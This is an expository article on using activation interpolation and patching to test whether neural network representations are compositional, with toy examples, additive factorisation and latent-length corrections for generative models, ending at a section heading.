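# Using activation interpolation to test whether a neural network's internal representations are compositional

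## Interpolating between internal states, and what "compositional" means

Activation interpolation is a way of studying a neural network's internal states. A researcher takes the states for two different inputs, forms a series of states between them, and runs each one through the rest of the network to produce an output. If the inputs are photographs of a young face and an old face, the outputs might show a face ageing gradually, but they might also show a blur or jump from one face to the other. Researchers use the outcome to argue about how the network represents things, and in particular whether it represents a thing by combining representations of its parts. The method was developed on image models in the 2010s and is now also used on language models. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), for example, uses paths through the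 average internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for weekdays, months, letters and ages.

### Activations, layers and outputs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, applies arithmetic fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer outputs for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. (Much of the literature, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), calls this a "representation".) An activation often contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. We can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, so we can measure the distance between two activations or draw a line from one to the other.

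*Manifold Mixup* (2018), a paper on training classifiers, splits a network at layer k as f(x) = f_k(g_k(x)), where g_k is everything up to layer k and f_k is everything after it. An interpolation test runs g_k on two inputs to get two states, then gives f_k a state between them that g_k may never produce for any input.

A network's output depends on the kind of network. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the main families.

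- A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which maps a vector of random noise to an image, and a discriminator, which scores images as real or generated. Training adjusts the two against each other until generated images resemble the training data. The noise vector is the generator's latent, the general name for a vector from which a generative model produces an output.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over latents, and a decoder, which maps a latent back to an image. Training favours accurate reconstruction and also holds the latents close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a latent drawn at random from that distribution should decode to something plausible.
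- A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, using a network that training has fitted to reverse a fixed process of adding noise to data. This leaves several places to interpolate: between two starting noises, say, or between activations inside the denoising network at some step.
- A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer adds two updates to that vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and one from a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

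So the first three families typically produce output that a person can look at, while a language model produces a probability distribution, which is harder to judge.

### The procedure

Call the two recorded activations A and B. They are the endpoints, and the straight path between them consists of the states

h(t) = (1 − t)·A + t·B, for t from 0 to 1.

At t = 0 this is A, at t = 1 it is B, and at t = 0.5 each number in the list is the average of its values in A and B. This is called linear interpolation.

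Activation patching is a technique for putting such a state into a running network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, then observing the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of storing an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then running "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation replacing the original at the same layer and position. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the stored activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Interpolation uses the same procedure but inserts a mixture of the two activations instead of the stored one alone.

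Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran the full procedure on small open language models. For one pair of prompts it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The house at the end of the street was very" and store the activation after the first layer, at the last token. This is A. (The model's top prediction for the next word is "quiet".)
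2. Do the same with "The house at the end of the street was in" to get B. (Top prediction: "a".)
3. Compute the mixture for 50 evenly spaced values of t.
4. For each mixture, run the first prompt again, overwrite the activation at that same layer and token with the mixture, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Measure how far the vector after the last layer has moved from its value in the unpatched run, and how the scores of the two top predictions have shifted against each other.

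The two prompts differ only in their last word. In a model of this kind, earlier positions cannot depend on later ones, so everything outside the patched slot is identical in both runs, and at t = 1 the patched run is the same as an ordinary run on the second prompt. Janiak and colleagues also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In those pairs, the other positions still hold the first prompt when t reaches 1, so the path ends in a hybrid state that no ordinary input would produce.

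An autoencoder has no surrounding context to account for, so one can encode two images, mix their latents and decode the mixture. A GAN doesn't need the encoding step, since one can draw two latents at random and mix those.

### A red square and a blue circle

Suppose a network processes pictures of single coloured shapes. Its representation is compositional, with colour and shape as the parts, if a single rule produces the internal state for every picture by combining a representation of its colour with a representation of its shape. The rule then uses the same representation of red for a red square and a red circle. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) gives the general form as ψ(x) = C(ψ₁(a₁), …, ψₙ(aₙ)), where a₁ to aₙ are the parts of the input x, each ψᵢ maps one part to a vector independently of the others, and C combines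 the vectors.

As it stands, this rules out almost nothing. C could be a lookup table that assigns an unrelated vector to each pair of colour and shape, since a lookup table is a function. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) make this point with idioms in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*. Some function maps the words of "he kicked the bucket" to its meaning, but the idiom is not considered compositional. They therefore require the combining rule to be simple compared with the variety of states it accounts for, which makes compositionality a matter of degree.

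The simplest rule that does any work is addition:

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape) + constant.

This is additive factorisation. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) defines it for any number of factors and shows how to find the vectors. The constant is the average of all the states. The vector u(red) is the average state of the red things minus that constant, and likewise for the other colours and the shapes. Without the constant the vectors would be arbitrary, since you could add anything to every colour vector and subtract it from every shape vector without changing the sums.

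Equivalently, changing red to blue moves the state by the same displacement whatever the shape. Take a toy network whose states have two numbers. If the red square is at (3, 1), the blue square at (1, 1) and the red circle at (3, 4), then additive factorisation puts the blue circle at (1, 4). If the network instead puts it at (2, 4), no choice of part vectors fits all four states exactly. A state's interaction term is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting sum. Here it is (0.25, 0) for the red square and the blue circle, and (−0.25, 0) for the other two. One would expect something similar in language for "green house", an example from Trager and colleagues, because the phrase has a meaning of its own that "green" and "house" do not supply separately.

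Additive factorisation is a strong claim. A result of Trager and colleagues implies that if a network represents ten colours and ten shapes this way, the vectors for all 100 combinations must fit in a space of at most 19 dimensions. In a large network, 100 unrelated vectors would need 100 dimensions.

It is also too narrow to stand for composition in general. If a picture of a red square and a blue circle is represented by the sum of its four concepts, a picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same representation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise this problem with number sequences, where a plain sum is the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. They argue instead for the tensor product representation, which multiplies each item (the filler) by a vector for the slot it occupies (the role) and then adds up the products. With shapes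 as fillers and colours as roles, the scene becomes square⊗red + circle⊗blue, which differs from the swapped scene. (⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other.) This representation follows one simple rule, so it is compositional by any reasonable standard. Yet changing red to blue now moves the square's state in one direction and the circle's in another, so additive factorisation of colour and shape fails.

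Whether the sum works therefore depends on what counts as a part. When the roles are fixed slots, such as subject, verb and object, the same code predicts that swapping one filler shifts the state by a constant amount, so additivity holds again. Zhang and McCoy fitted fixed-slot codes to activations for simple sentences. The fit accounted for over 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and over 60% in three language models, which is substantial but could leave a good deal of the variance in the language models unexplained.

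### Three claims under one word

So far, "compositional" has described states. The word also has two other meanings, and evidence for one of the three may not be evidence for the others.

The claim that a network's internal states are compositional means that the network builds them from parts. It concerns how activations for different inputs relate to each other, and additive factorisation is one precise version of it.

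A separate claim is that the model computes the intermediate steps on its way to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied two-step tasks, such as finding the antonym of an English word and translating it into Spanish. They decoded the residual stream layer by layer to see whether the intermediate answer appears. In Llama 3 (3B), the signal for "authentic" does appear between "bogus" and "auténtico". But when the task is to give the birth year of a film's director, the model can get the year right with no detectable trace of the director. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). The decoding method finds only some of what an activation contains, so failing to find the intermediate answer is weaker evidence than finding it. Still, the difference between the tasks is hard to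 explain if the model always computes the intermediate steps.

The remaining claim, that the model handles new combinations of familiar parts, is about behaviour. For example, a vision model that was trained on cows and beaches only separately should still recognise a cow on a beach. Khandelwal and Pavlick expected step-by-step computation to help with this kind of generalisation, but they did not test whether it does.

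The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this requires structured mental representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) objects that machine-learning benchmarks inspired by this argument mostly measure behaviour. Simple modelling tricks are enough to score well on SCAN, a well-known test in which a model must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, so a good score doesn't show that the model's representations are structured. A network with well-structured internal states may also score badly because a later component fails to use them.

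*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves one fairly tight link between behaviour and states. If simple linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts work on all combinations, and give the same probabilities whichever valid training set is used, then the states must factorise additively, meaning that each state is a sum of vectors for its parts. The proof covers concepts with two values each and a standard training method, and Uselis and colleagues call the same-probabilities requirement an idealisation. The vision models they measured factorise this way only partly, with sums of part vectors explaining roughly 40 to 60% of the relevant variance.

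Interpolation acts on states, so it could most directly support the claim about states. Extending that claim to computation or to new combinations requires a further argument.

### Why coherent in-between outputs looked like evidence

Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure. If averaging two latents gives a single sharp face instead, the latents must be organised by something closer to the pictures' content than pixels are. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) similarly took meaningful changes along a path through latent space, such as objects appearing in a room, as a sign that the model had learned relevant representations, and sharp transitions as a possible sign of memorisation. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) described interpolation as a common way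 to show that a model had not simply memorised its training examples.

Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, went a little further and argued that good interpolation shows that an autoencoder has captured some of the structure of its data. They also pointed out that the usual training objectives don't reward good interpolation, which is presumably part of why it looked so informative. It is less informative when training does reward it. *Manifold Mixup*, for example, trains classifiers on mixed states with mixed labels, so one should expect sensible behaviour between states. Berthelot and colleagues conceded, however, that a "semantically meaningful combination" of two inputs is ill-defined, and capturing "some structure" is a much weaker conclusion than being "built from parts".

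The step from structure to parts has an older source, *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012). In it, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues supposed that a network had perfectly separated an object's identity from its pose and lighting. The plausible states would then fill a flat region, and a straight line between two of them would stay inside it. In their experiments, mixtures made at deeper layers looked more plausible.

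That argument goes from separated factors to good interpolation. Inferring separated factors from coherent outputs reverses it, which is only safe if little else produces coherent outputs. The network's remaining layers could also produce them. The researcher sees f_k(h(t)), the mixture after those layers have processed it, and training has shaped them to produce plausible faces or fluent text. How much, then, do coherent outputs between two internal states establish about whether the network builds its states from parts, and what else would a researcher have to measure before concluding that it does?

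## What a compositional representation predicts along a straight path

If a network's states factorise additively, as u(colour) + v(shape) + constant, we can work out what a straight path between two of them must look like. We can use the toy network again, where the first number of each state encodes colour and the second encodes shape. The red square is at (3, 1), the blue square at (1, 1), the red circle at (3, 4) and the blue circle at (1, 4).

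### Endpoints that differ in one part

Take the red square and the blue square as endpoints. The state at t is

h(t) = (1 − t)·u(red) + t·u(blue) + v(square) + constant.

The two endpoints contribute (1 − t) and t of the same shape vector, which add up to one full shape vector at every t. In the toy network the path is (3 − 2t, 1), so the second number stays at 1. If the later layers compute shape from the shape component alone, every output on the path should show a square, whatever its colour. If a circle appeared halfway, then either the states do not factorise additively or the colour component affects the shape that the later layers compute.

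Passing this test is weak evidence, because a network can pass it without factorising at all. Suppose a linear classifier assigns the shape label by computing a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each label and picking the label with the highest score. The score for "square" minus the score for any other label is then also a weighted sum, so at any point on the path it equals (1 − t) times its value at A plus t times its value at B. If the classifier labels both A and B "square", both values are positive, so it also labels every point between them "square", however the network represents squares.

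Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, prove that in the last layer of a typical classifier, the states that get the same label form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight path between any two of its points. This isn't guaranteed at earlier layers, because several nonlinear steps still follow, so they measured it there. They took pairs of states that led to the same label, placed ten evenly spaced points on the path between them, ran each point through the remaining layers and counted how many kept the label. They found approximate convexity in models of images, audio, text, human movement and blood cells. Their labels were whole classes, such as spoken digits or newsgroup topics, rather than parts that combine with other parts. Since convexity seems to hold so widely, even for whole classes, it is weak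 evidence that a representation is compositional.

The one-part test also cannot distinguish addition from multiplication. Suppose a network builds each state by multiplying a colour vector and a shape vector number by number, with red = (1, 2), blue = (2, 1) and square = (1, 3). The red square is at (1, 6) and the blue square is at (2, 3). Their midpoint, (1.5, 4.5), is the average of red and blue combined with an unchanged square, as it would be if the network added the vectors.

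Additivity also requires the path for circles to run parallel to the path for squares. In the first toy network, the paths are parallel, with (3 − 2t, 4) for circles and (3 − 2t, 1) for squares. Under the product rule they are not, because going from red to blue moves the square by (1, −3) and the circle by (3, −1). Seeing this difference requires all four states, and a single path includes only two of them.

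### Endpoints that differ in two parts

Now let the endpoints be the red square and the blue circle. Their midpoint is

½[u(red) + u(blue)] + ½[v(square) + v(circle)] + constant.

The midpoint of the red circle and the blue square is the same as the midpoint of the red square and the blue circle, since both are half the sum of the same four part vectors. In the toy network, (3, 1) and (1, 4) average to (2, 2.5), and so do (3, 4) and (1, 1). The four states are the corners of a parallelogram, whose diagonals cross at their midpoints.

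So the midpoint contains no information about which colour went with which shape, and the later layers can't restore it. If a researcher inserts each pair's midpoint into the same run, with any random noise held constant, those layers receive identical input and must produce identical output. That output might look sensible, such as a purple square with rounded corners, but it must be the same for both pairs.

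Plain sums have the same problem with scenes of two objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls it the superposition catastrophe. A midpoint has this problem because it is half the sum of the two endpoints.

When the states don't quite factorise, the midpoints separate. Move the blue circle to (2, 4), as in the previous section, and they become (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 2.5). The gap, (0.5, 0), is twice the interaction term of (0.25, 0). The factor of two is general for a two-by-two grid. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, work out the interaction term for the words "woman", "man", "queen" and "king" as

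¼(woman − man − queen + king),

which is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, the familiar word-analogy rule. If the four states had nothing to do with each other, they would typically form a tetrahedron, and the two diagonal paths would never meet at all.

A similar result holds for linear classifiers. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) describes coloured shapes whose neural states sit at the corners of a square. A classifier trained to tell the shapes apart on red stimuli also works on blue ones. But no linear classifier can separate the red triangle and blue circle from the red circle and blue triangle, because its average score is the same for both pairs. If the states are at random positions instead, a linear classifier can usually separate those pairs, but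 one trained on red stimuli usually fails on blue ones. In the paper's brain recordings from one monkey, linear classifiers could decode almost all of the 35 ways of splitting eight task conditions into halves, and classifiers for a few variables, such as the shape of the cue, also generalised across conditions, so a representation can apparently be approximately additive and still carry information about pairings.

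It is risky to dismiss a small gap between midpoints, because a small part of an embedding can hold important information. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied embeddings of two-object scenes from CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders that map images and captions into a shared space. In the image encoder, sums of vectors for attributes such as colour and shape explained up to 71% of the variance, and giving each whole object its own vector raised this only to 84%. They then subtracted the attribute vectors and trained classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 94% to 5% on individual attributes, but only from 96% to 85% on whole objects. Most of the information about which attributes belonged together was therefore in the smaller part left after the subtraction.

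A large gap between midpoints, however, doesn't show that a representation is not compositional. Under the product rule above, the red square and blue circle have their midpoint at (3.5, 3.5), and the red circle and blue square have theirs at (2.5, 2.5), even though the rule is simple. Uselis and colleagues also found a similar case in small transformers they trained from scratch on synthetic scenes. With enough training data, these transformers recognised objects with combinations of attributes they had never encountered. A purely additive formula for their embeddings recovered the attributes but not the objects, whereas a formula that also included products of attribute vectors recovered both. The shared midpoint is therefore a test of additive factorisation specifically.

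### Why one path can't check the shared midpoint

An ordinary interpolation test follows one diagonal, which does not pass through the other two combinations. In the toy network, the path from the red square to the blue circle is (3 − 2t, 1 + 3t). To reach the red circle at (3, 4), t would have to be 0 for the colour and 1 for the shape. Colour and shape change together, so the path never combines all of one endpoint's colour with all of the other endpoint's shape.

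The states for the red circle and the blue square could complete a parallelogram with those for the red square and the blue circle, or they could lie anywhere else, without changing the path between the red square and the blue circle or the outputs along it. A single path is therefore compatible with an interaction term of any size.

The outputs along the path can misleadingly suggest that the network is recombining parts. Suppose the later layers produce red whenever the first number is above 1.5 and a circle whenever the second is above 2.5. On the way from the red square to the blue circle, the shape flips at t = 0.5 and the colour at t = 0.75, so the output is a red circle for a quarter of the path. At t = 0.6, however, the state is (1.8, 2.8), some way from the real red circle at (3, 4). Any two endpoints can produce such a stretch if separate classifiers for colour and shape flip at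 different points. The stretch shows that the later layers determine colour and shape separately, but it doesn't show where the network puts the state for an actual red circle.

One could compare the two midpoints directly, without running the later layers at all. Running them shows whether a gap makes any difference to the output. Equal outputs are weaker evidence than equal states, though, because the later layers might turn two quite different midpoints into the same grey blur. (Running the combination test on a real model raises further issues, which a later section covers.)

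### Coherent paths without composition

A network's output can change gradually along a path even if its representation isn't compositional. Suppose the later layers never change the output by more than L for each unit that the activation moves. If we split a path of length D into 50 equal steps, no step can change the output by more than L·D/50. Ordinary networks have such a bound over any limited region, although it may be large, and it exists whatever the activations represent. For example, you could assign a random vector to every picture in a collection and train a smooth decoder to reproduce each picture from its vector. The output would still change gradually between any two pictures if the steps were small enough.

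The outputs along the path also have to be plausible, but training can achieve this independently of compositionality. Berthelot and colleagues deliberately trained for it by adding a critic network that estimates the mixing proportion t from a decoded mixture. They trained the autoencoder to make the critic's estimate zero, so that mixtures would look like ordinary reconstructions. In one of their experiments, each image was a single line running outward from the centre, and only its angle varied. The autoencoder with the critic learned to rotate the line smoothly between two endpoints. This interpolation is highly coherent, even though the images have no separate parts for the network to combine.

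Memorisation can produce gradual paths as well. Imagine a decoder that stores a set of examples, each with its internal state, and outputs a weighted average of them. The weight of an example is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance from the current state to the stored one and τ controls how quickly the weights fall off. (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* uses weights of this form for a different purpose, to turn distances from average states into probabilities.) With only two stored examples, D apart, the weight of the second one along the path is

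1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2t)·D/τ)).

If D/τ is 4, the weight rises gradually, from 0.02 at t = 0 to 0.12 at t = 0.25, 0.50 at t = 0.5, 0.88 at t = 0.75 and 0.98 at t = 1. If D/τ is 40, the same decoder switches suddenly, with the weight staying below 0.001 until t = 0.4 and exceeding 0.999 by t = 0.6.

When the outputs are pictures, a gradual change from one memorised example to another produces a double exposure, which is easy to notice. When the outputs are next-token probabilities, a mixture of two distributions is also a distribution and may not look unusual. A decoder that has memorised a long series of examples, such as yearly photographs of one person, can output them in order if their states lie in order along the path. Berthelot and colleagues argued that good interpolation implies an autoencoder has not simply memorised a small collection of examples. This seems right for a small collection,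 where the decoder can only produce copies and double exposures between the endpoints, but the inference gets weaker as the collection grows.

The states in such a decoder needn't share any parts. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) describes a code with one feature for each combination, which avoids the superposition problem but has no shared parts. For colours and shapes, this code could put the red square at (1, 0, 0, 0), the red circle at (0, 1, 0, 0), the blue square at (0, 0, 1, 0) and the blue circle at (0, 0, 0, 1). The path from the red square to the blue circle is (1 − t, 0, 0, t), and a smooth decoder could turn it into a plausible sequence of pictures. But the midpoint of that path is (½, 0, 0, ½), while the midpoint between the red circle and the blue square is (0, ½, ½, 0), and the two have no active features in common.

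### Composition without coherent paths

The inference also fails in the other direction. Additive factorisation constrains how vectors for different parts combine, but not how the vectors for different values of the same part relate to each other, so those vectors may lie on a curve.

If the seven weekdays are equally spaced on a circle of radius r, Thursday is three steps on from Monday, an angle of 3 × 360°/7 ≈ 154°. The midpoint of the chord between them lies r·cos(77°) ≈ 0.22r from the centre. The nearest days are Tuesday and Wednesday, the two between Monday and Thursday, but each is about 0.81r away, almost the distance between neighbouring days on the circle (0.87r). Saturday, the farthest, is 1.22r away. The later layers therefore receive a state that isn't close to any weekday and points only weakly to Tuesday and Wednesday.

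Now let the weekday combine with an event, so that z(day, event) = u(day) + v(event) + constant. This factorises perfectly. A meeting on Monday and a party on Thursday have the same midpoint as a party on Monday and a meeting on Thursday, because the derivation never used the positions of the days relative to each other. The weekday combines freely with every event, and the straight path from Monday to Thursday may still give nonsense. (Llama's average states for weekdays do lie in order round a loop, and a later section describes the paths that researchers measured there.)

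The theory also allows this freedom within a part. Uselis and colleagues prove that a certain kind of generalisation requires additive states, but their proof constrains only how colours relate to shapes, not how the vectors for red and blue relate to each other. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) uses this freedom to find the parts, since directions that belong to different parts obey the parallelogram rule, while directions within one part may mix arbitrarily.

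*How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small diffusion model on images of a blob at varying positions. Opposite edges of the image were joined, so horizontal and vertical position were both circular. The model represented the two positions in mostly separate sets of directions. In the ideal case, a position (x, y) has the state (cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y), which is the sum of one vector for each circle. But for every pair of blobs half a turn apart both horizontally and vertically, the midpoint of their states is (0, 0, 0, 0).

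Some concepts have no intermediate values. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) discusses the proposal that categories are convex regions of a space, with colours, tastes and vowels as examples. It makes sense to ask what lies between two colours, but much less sense to ask what lies between singular and plural, or between French and German. Even if a network combined grammatical number with every noun by simple addition, there would be no correct output halfway from "dog" to "dogs". A sudden jump in the output may therefore reflect the concept rather than a lack of compositional structure.

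A model may be able to combine features without being able to interpolate between their values, even where intermediate values exist. Liang and colleagues trained further models on images of a horizontal and a vertical stripe at specified positions, leaving out a range of positions. When the requested horizontal position was in the missing range and the vertical one was familiar, the models usually got the vertical position right and the horizontal one wrong. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models "compose well but interpolate poorly". Interpolation here means producing an output for an unseen label, not following a path between activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about such paths. The result may also not hold for diffusion models in general, since *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) reports that they can generate in-between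 values without having trained on them. Both papers treat interpolation and composition as separate abilities.

### Four outcomes and the hypotheses they fit

Outputs along a path can pass through intermediate values in order, blend the two endpoints, stay nearly constant and then switch suddenly, or stop resembling natural outputs. The autoencoders that Berthelot and colleagues trained on the line images came close to showing all four patterns. The one trained with the critic rotated the line smoothly. One trained to remove noise from its inputs often faded between the two images. One trained with dropout, which randomly deletes part of the latent during training, repeated the first image and then jumped to the second. A plain autoencoder produced intermediate images that mostly didn't look like real lines. The VAE fitted none of these patterns neatly, since its lines looked realistic but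 their angles changed erratically or indirectly. All of the autoencoders learned from the same kind of image, with a single varying property, so the differences must come from how each one was trained rather than from what there was to compose.

Each outcome is possible with additive states and without them.

| Outcome | With additive states | Without additive states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered passage | The vectors for the varying part lie roughly in order along a line, and the later layers can handle points between them | Training has made in-between outputs plausible, or the decoder has stored a series of examples in that order |
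| Blend of the endpoints | The midpoint lies near the state for an input that contains both things | The later layers are close to linear over this distance, or the decoder averages stored examples |
| Plateau and sudden switch | The concept has no intermediate value, or the later layers sort states into categories | The decoder returns the nearest stored example |
| Breakdown | The vectors for the varying part lie on a curve, and the path cuts across it | The states in between have no connection to any input |

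Blends are easy to misjudge. If the later layers were exactly linear, the output at t would be (1 − t) times the output at A plus t times the output at B, so every path would produce a blend whatever the states represented. A blend can also be correct. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP places a scene with two objects near the straight line between the scenes that contain each object alone. In such a space, an image generator that drew a red cube beside a blue sphere at the midpoint would be rendering that state reasonably, though a researcher expecting one purple object might count it as a failure.

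If interpolation passes through a part's values in order, that favours the view that the values lie along a line rather than a tight curve. It doesn't show whether the part combines with others by a fixed rule. If interpolation breaks down, that counts against additive factorisation only when there is independent reason to think that the values lie near a line and that the later layers can handle the points between them, and the first of these conditions fails for weekdays.

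## Choosing endpoints and keeping the path among states the model expects

An interpolation path can fail because of how the researcher chose its endpoints, or because the states between them have statistical properties that the later layers' inputs never had in training. Neither cause is evidence about how the network represents concepts, so researchers need to rule out both before interpreting the outputs.

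### Choosing the endpoints

To test how a network handles one attribute, the endpoints should differ in that attribute and in nothing else. This is harder in language than it looks, because a single word can change many attributes at once. When Janiak and colleagues changed the last word of a prompt from "very" to "in", they changed its part of speech and the kinds of word that could follow. The output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. With "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate. The model, the layer and the number of altered words were the same, so the choice of pair alone can decide which outcome a researcher sees. (In larger Qwen2 models the contrast was smaller.)

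Endpoints that differ in many attributes may also produce longer flat stretches. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* compared directions for single concepts, such as gender, verb tense or language, with mixtures of those directions in six open language models. Moving an early activation in a single-concept direction affected later layers more than moving it in a mixed direction. If this carries over to paths between prompts, a difference spread across many attributes would take longer to show in the output than an equally large difference in one.

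Another option is to average the states of many inputs that share a value of the attribute, so that the details of individual inputs cancel out. Anything correlated with the attribute survives the averaging, though. White made a "smile vector" for a generative model of faces by subtracting the average latent of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. In the training set, CelebA, smiling men make up 17% of the photographs, unsmiling men 25%, smiling women 31% and unsmiling women 27%. Men are therefore 35% of the smiling group but 48% of the unsmiling group. If the latents factorise additively, the difference between the averages is

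[u(smile) − u(no smile)] + 0.13·[v(female) − v(male)],

so subtracting this vector to remove a smile also makes the face a little more masculine. White saw this in the images, and got rid of it by repeating photographs until the groups were balanced.

Matched pairs are better when the attribute can be changed artificially. White first used CelebA's labels to make a vector for removing blur, but it also brightened the pictures, apparently because annotators were more likely to call a dark photograph blurry. White then blurred a large set of photographs and compared their average latent with that of the originals, which gave a vector without this side effect.

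Researchers using a GAN or a diffusion model can sample latents for the endpoints from the distribution used in training, or recover a latent from each of the real photographs they want to use. In a diffusion model, recovering a latent usually means inversion, which runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards from the image to the noise. Inversion lets researchers choose what the endpoints depict, but it is approximate, and the recovered latents may differ systematically from sampled ones.

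The number of steps depends on what the test has to detect. *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models* (Bodin, Stere and colleagues, 2024) generated three images between each pair of endpoints, which is enough to check whether in-between images look plausible. But three points leave gaps of a quarter of the path, and a sudden switch could fall anywhere within one. The 50 points that Janiak and colleagues used reduce the gaps to about 2%. It seems sensible to start with a coarse path and add points where the output changes fastest. One should then report the width of the switch, since a gradual change can look sudden when the points are too far apart.

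### Why the midpoint is too short

The latents of GANs and diffusion models are often vectors of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. White's example has 100 dimensions. The square of each number averages 1 and has variance 2, so the squared length of the vector averages 100 with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The length is therefore about 10, with a standard deviation of about 14/(2 × 10) = 0.7, because a small change in the squared length changes the length by about that amount divided by twice the length. Almost all latents in this example lie in a thin shell about 10 from the origin.

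Each number in the average of two such latents, ½A + ½B, has variance ¼ + ¼ = ½. The squared length of this vector averages 50, so its length is about 7.1. This is 2.9 below the typical length, or roughly four standard deviations.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions, because the midpoint's shortfall in length grows with the square root of the number of dimensions while the standard deviation of the length stays near 0.7. Latents in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, have 36,864 numbers and a typical length of 192. The midpoint of two such latents has a length of about 136, about 80 standard deviations too short.

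Probability density doesn't reveal the problem. The density of this distribution is highest at the origin, so midpoints, which are closer to the origin than typical samples, have a higher density. Samples still almost never land near the origin, because in many dimensions that region has a tiny share of the volume. When Bodin and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the origin itself, it failed to generate a plausible image.

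### Correcting the length

White's solution was spherical interpolation, which the animation researcher Ken Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for rotations. If θ is the angle between A and B, the path is

s(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ]·A + [sin(tθ)/sin θ]·B.

Independent vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so θ is close to 90°. At the midpoint, the spherical path therefore gives each endpoint a weight of about sin 45° = 0.71, compared with 0.5 on the straight path, and the length returns to about 10. White compared the two paths between the same endpoints in a GAN and found that the straight path gave weak images near the centre, while the spherical path did not.

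The formula keeps the length constant only if the endpoints are equally long. Otherwise the path can bulge outwards, as Landolsi and Kahl (2025) point out in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*. For example, if A is twice as long as B and the angle between them is 150°, some vectors along the path are more than a third longer than A. One can avoid this by using the formula only for the direction and setting the length separately, for example by changing it steadily from A's length to B's.

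Bodin and colleagues derived a more general correction. Suppose y = Σwₖxₖ is a weighted sum of any number of independent latents, each from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C. Then y has mean αμ and covariance βC, where

α = Σwₖ and β = Σwₖ².

To restore the original distribution, divide y by √β and adjust the mean:

z = y/√β + (1 − α/√β)·μ.

Dividing by √β rescales the mean along with the random part, so the second term corrects the mean. At the midpoint of a straight path, β is ½, so the correction multiplies y by 1.41. With the spherical weights and θ = 90°, β is sin²((1 − t)·90°) + sin²(t·90°) = 1, so spherical interpolation needs no further correction when the mean is zero.

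For two latents with mean zero, the general correction only rescales the points of the straight path. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that a straight path rescaled to constant length follows the same arc as spherical interpolation, but at an uneven speed. With perpendicular endpoints of equal length, the rescaled straight path has turned 18° at t = 0.25 and the spherical path 22.5°, so comparing them at equal t can mislead. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, when mixing the vector for a masked word with a vector for candidate words, spherical mixing was more accurate than straight mixing rescaled to the same length. Both methods follow the same arc, so the difference presumably comes from how far along it each one goes at a given mixing weight.

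### What the correction changes in Stable Diffusion

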